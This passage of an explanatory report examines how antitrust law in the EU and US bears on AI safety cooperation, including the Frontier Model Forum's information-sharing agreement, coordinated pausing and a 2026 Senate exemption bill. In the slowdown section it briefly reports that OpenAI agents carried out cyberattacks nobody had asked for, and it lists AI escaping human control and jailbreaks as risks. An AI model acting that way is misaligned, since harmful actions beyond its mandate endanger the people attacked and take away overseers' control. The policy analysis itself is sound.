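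The 2023 guidelines largely keep the earlier conditions for standards. They also set out when a group may limit participation without restricting competition. It may do so if several standards compete, or if it probably could not have adopted the standard with everyone involved. It may also start with a small group to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can take part at major milestones. This would allow a few laboratories with the right expertise to draft a safety test before opening the work to others.

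Hua and Belfield apply the conditions to the Partnership on AI and find that its procedure falls short. Its standards are voluntary and free to read on its website, and it consults the public before adopting them. But when Hua and Belfield wrote, neither its steering committees nor its executive committee held formal votes, and it was unclear how the Partnership took account of consultation responses. They contrast it with the engineering body IEEE, which publishes its rules, holds formal votes and lets anyone appeal. They recommend that the Partnership publish a clear guide to its process, because its members are large enough for even a voluntary standard to spread widely.

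### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that leading AI companies set up in 2023, now does much of what Hua and Belfield could discuss only as a proposal. Its March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes a voluntary agreement that all its members had signed. Felstead is concerned that antitrust scrutiny may deter such cooperation. That concern did not prevent this agreement, but the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define what they could share and set up legal protections.

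The agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and "capabilities of concern". A threat might be a group trying to steal a model. Telling rivals about it reveals little about a company's plans. The Commission's guidelines describe a similar case, in which social media platforms share details of a seller of counterfeit goods, and the Commission does not regard that exchange as a restriction by object. Vulnerabilities include "jailbreaks", ways to get past a model's safeguards. Reports of vulnerabilities are usually less sensitive than product plans, unless they also explain how the company trained the model.

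Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive category. They include the ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. If a company reports such an ability in a model already on sale, competitors could have tested the model themselves, but a report on an unreleased model reveals how advanced the company's next product is.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It credits the Forum's "legal and technical infrastructure" with ensuring antitrust compliance, but does not explain how. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier said that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

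The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, gives more detail. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, detecting attacks and strengthening safeguards. Hua and Belfield recommend this kind of limit on use. One permitted purpose is developing models safely, which includes creating artificial data for further training. That work may involve the people who build a company's products, so it is harder to separate from commercial development than detecting attacks is.

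The Frontier Model Forum lacks the independence that Hua and Belfield ask of an auditor. According to its *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up its operating board, and members' fees fund the Forum. The fees alone would not be a problem, but the companies' control of the board makes the Forum closer to a trade association. Whether an exchange is lawful therefore depends on what the members share, and the Forum hosting it does not protect them.

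Access is also limited. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership* page in September 2024, applicants had to show that they could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, had a record of safety work, and would support the Forum financially for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. That definition is fairly objective, but judging a company's commitment to safety leaves more room for discretion.

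If the shared information helps members build better products, shutting out a capable competitor could itself restrict competition. The Commission discusses a comparable arrangement in which producers of essential medicines share data to prevent shortages. It suggests that only a consultant should receive the sensitive data, that any producer should be able to join, even one outside the association, and that the exchange should stop once the shortages are no longer urgent. The Forum's agreement has no such end point, because new models keep creating new risks.

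The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. This would reduce the risk of unfair exclusion but also leave fewer competitors outside, which is the "catch-22" that Hua and Belfield found in the Assist Clause.

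## Guidance, comfort letters, safe harbours and exemptions

A company that follows the 2021 advice can still be wrong about the law, and it may find out only when an authority investigates or a customer sues. Governments can reduce this uncertainty in several ways, which differ mainly in how well they protect companies from private lawsuits.

| Form of assurance | Who gives it | Whom it binds | Does it stop private lawsuits? |
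|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | A competition authority, to everyone | At most the authority itself | No, though a judge may find it persuasive. |
| Comfort letter | A competition authority, to particular companies | No court, and the authority can change its mind | No. |
| Safe harbour | A legislature or an authority | Everyone if it has the force of law, otherwise at most the authority | Only if it has the force of law. |
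| Statutory exemption | A legislature | Authorities and courts | It defeats a claim about exempt conduct, but companies may first have to prove in court that they qualify. |

Private lawsuits matter most in the United States, where businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases and can win three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal agencies have decided not to.

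Hua and Belfield use the term "safe harbor" for the existing EU block exemption for joint research, which a leading AI company may be too large to qualify for. They suggest that the European Commission's framework for cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic might lead to a more flexible approach. They tell companies to seek specialist advice in hard cases, and do not ask the authorities for any new instrument.

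### What the European Commission offers

In April 2020, the Commission published its COVID-19 framework for companies that wanted to work together against shortages of medicines and medical equipment. Exceptionally, it offered comfort letters about particular projects. The first went to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers whose members wanted to coordinate the supply of hospital medicines. The cooperation had to be temporary, necessary to increase output, and no wider than the shortage required.

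The framework is a good precedent for getting a quick official answer in an emergency. It is a poor precedent for an agreement to slow AI development, because the drug makers wanted to produce more, whereas AI developers that agree to delay a model would produce less. The framework fits a joint response to a newly discovered security flaw much better.

In October 2022 the Commission withdrew the framework and adopted a revised notice on informal guidance. Companies can ask for a guidance letter on a question that existing law does not resolve, if a public answer would be useful. The Commission may refuse, and it does not answer hypothetical questions. A letter does not bind national courts, and the Commission can re-examine the same agreement later. Laboratories ready to start exchanging incident reports could probably frame a suitable question. The Assist Clause is harder to ask about because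 the event that triggers it may never happen.

The chapter on sustainability in the Commission's 2023 guidelines could be a model for guidance on AI safety. It includes a safe harbour for sustainability standards. To qualify, the process for setting the standard must be open and transparent, no company may be forced to join, and members must be free to exceed the standard. Members may not exchange unnecessary sensitive information, and outsiders must have access to the result. The standard also must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the members' combined market share is no more than 20%. Most of these conditions resemble what Hua and Belfield already recommend for AI standards, so a similar passage on AI would mainly add certainty.

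The same chapter is also relevant because Article 101(3) requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, while a safer AI system benefits everybody. The Commission accepts that companies can count benefits to society if the customers harmed by an agreement largely overlap with the people who benefit, and those customers' share of the benefit makes up for the harm. Popular AI services have so many users that this overlap is plausible, but the companies would still have to prove the benefit.

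There is even a precedent for exempting an agreement to withdraw products. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The Commission could estimate how much electricity the agreement would save, whereas nobody can estimate with similar confidence how much a six-month delay would reduce the risk of an AI disaster.

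### American tools and Felstead's reforms

In an early submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Anthropic asked regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws", as quoted by Felstead. The request was modest because such guidance would explain the law without changing it.

Felstead agrees that uncertainty is a large part of the problem. He thinks most safety cooperation, including red-teaming and incident reports, may not raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would perhaps uphold most of it under the rule of reason. His 2025 paper offers two options for Congress and two for the federal agencies as starting points for discussion.

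Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this law, courts must judge joint research ventures and standard-setting bodies by the rule of reason. If participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, they can also limit their liability to actual damages, so a venture that caused $100 million of harm would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Participants may also recover their legal fees if they win.

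Felstead thinks the Act probably covers laboratories that design red-teaming tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. But the Act's main protection applies only to people making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation may fall outside it. He also doubts that the Act covers a development pause, because it excludes restrictions on output. He suggests that Congress permit such restrictions if they are demonstrably linked to a risk and the companies agree to them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

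Under this amendment, companies that agreed to a pause would escape automatic condemnation, but a court applying the rule of reason could still refuse to accept safety as a justification for competing less, as the Supreme Court did in the engineers' case. To prevent that, Congress would have to tell courts to count the safety benefit, or exempt the pause altogether.

The other option for Congress is an exemption for sharing information about AI risks. Companies that exchange information about cyber threats already have one under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Felstead supports a draft law by the Law Reform Institute that would create a similar exemption for information about risks from frontier AI models. The Institute also proposed that the agencies keep the power to ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

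The agencies could act sooner by issuing new guidelines. In 2000, they published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies presumed lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Felstead expects neither zone to help the leading AI laboratories much, so he wants the agencies to create a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least to confirm that they would apply the rule of reason.

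The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. He had become the FTC's chair by March 2026, when Felstead (2026) suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the agency might now want to write new ones. By late June the FTC and the Justice Department had opened a joint public inquiry into possible new guidelines. Several respondents asked for protection for safety cooperation between AI laboratories, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

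Laboratories can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, the nearest American equivalent of a comfort letter. They describe their plans, and the Department may tell them whether it intends to object, though it can still sue later. Felstead considers this more onerous than relying on general guidelines, but suggests that the Department could invite laboratories to apply. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so it would not help companies that have already reached an understanding.

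Guidelines and comfort letters do not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a new administration may enforce the law differently. They work best for cooperation that is probably lawful anyway, where companies mostly need reassurance.

### Why an agreed pause is the hardest case

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and is also the one most likely to cause antitrust problems. He analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

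Laboratories that each decide alone whether to pause cannot count on the others to do the same, but a court may automatically condemn a contract to pause. Alaga and Schuett also consider having each laboratory sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and tell them all when to stop. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product, even if the auditor leaked no secrets.

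A pause needs commitments, notification, ways to check compliance and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Anthropic has said publicly that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This is one company's statement, but if rivals answered with similar conditional promises, they would come close to what Hua and Belfield call an "agreement to agree", in this case about output.

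A law requiring developers to stop at a specified danger level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The Senate bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create two exemptions. One is for companies that exchange information or assistance about defined AI security risks. The other is for companies that agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, though the bill would not require them to do so.

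The risks include theft of a model by certain foreign states, help with making weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. They also include AI self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks called the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" in its announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). The announcement is mostly about Chinese espionage and sharing threat information, and includes support from Google. It does not mention agreements to delay development, although these depart further from existing law.

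Several conditions limit the exemptions:

- Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, so that other purposes account for no more than an insubstantial part of what they do.
- A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.
- Companies that agree on a delay must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
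- If anyone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.

The last condition means that customers could still sue companies that relied on the exemption, and the companies would have to win on the evidence. A market leader might struggle to show that it had no substantial commercial reason to hold everyone back.

The information exemption also does not permit exchanging price or cost information. This could exclude the compute accounting that Hua and Belfield discuss, because such accounting can reveal a laboratory's costs.

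The rules for delays are looser in some respects than those Felstead proposed. The companies must notify the Justice Department, but they do not need its approval or have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and the government must keep the notice from the public. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies fail to prove their case, or if the government shows that the agreement is likely to increase overall security risk, as might happen if a slowdown let less careful developers catch up.

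A related House amendment by Representative Latta, which the House Rules Committee published, would give the Attorney General and the FTC more control. Companies would have no exemption if either determined that they were not acting in good faith or were otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. This would better protect the public against abuse but give companies less certainty, because they could lose the exemption after they had begun to cooperate.

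Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether companies needed an exemption at all.

### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

Pressure for wider protection grew during the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the slowdown should begin.

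Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to halt training.

Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do alone. Companies in democratic countries would also coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

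Within this plan, a shared limit on the rate of progress is legally much riskier than common safety standards, because it is close to an agreement to restrict output.

Law360 reported that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors.

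The companies' critics share this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly), call the request "a ruse", but accept that companies can hold properly structured safety talks until the government takes the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. He questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

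A company that benefits from a slowdown can still be right about the danger, but its commercial interest is a good reason not to let it decide alone which risks justify a delay, how long the delay should last and who must take part. The Senate bill leaves these decisions to the companies unless a court intervenes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The Chamber published the answers in November without naming the experts.

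Opponents of an exemption argued that courts can already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, and that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. One preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers' incentives had already proved inadequate. Another feared that Congress would pass rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas the agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. Several suggested business review letters, and one asked for prompt replies to requests.

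One expert accepted that leaving the law unchanged might discourage useful cooperation, but still opposed an exemption. Another wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope. An expert who favoured guidance raised the most serious objection to relying on existing law. Citing the engineers' case, this expert doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

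That objection also limits what guidance can achieve. The agencies can promise not to sue over a slowdown, but they cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and the subscribers who sued in September would not have to follow the agencies' view. Companies that agree to slow down would need legislation to get reliable protection.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation that would bind developers directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. If the law set the limits, companies would not have to agree on them with one another.

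### How the requests compare with the 2021 advice

Anthropic's request for guidance on safety cooperation and the Senate bill's exemption for sharing information both mostly concern arrangements that Hua and Belfield think companies can make lawful by design. The bill's limit on how companies may use what they learn resembles the contractual limits and separate teams that the 2021 paper recommends. Companies such as the members of the Frontier Model Forum already share safety information without the exemption, but the bill could let them share more detail sooner, before their engineers know exactly which facts matter.

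The requested coordinated slowdown belongs with the cases that Hua and Belfield find hard: an Assist Clause carried out late in the race, or an agreement to postpone a launch. They advise leaving viable competitors outside the arrangement, but the Senate bill does not require this. Every leading developer could join the same delay, which would remove the "catch-22" under American law but also the competition that might expose a delay as self-serving.

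An American exemption does not change Article 101, so developers that slowed down together under the Senate bill would still have to justify the agreement under EU law or design it so that the slowdown did not affect the European market. The second option is hardly possible if they train one model for the whole world.
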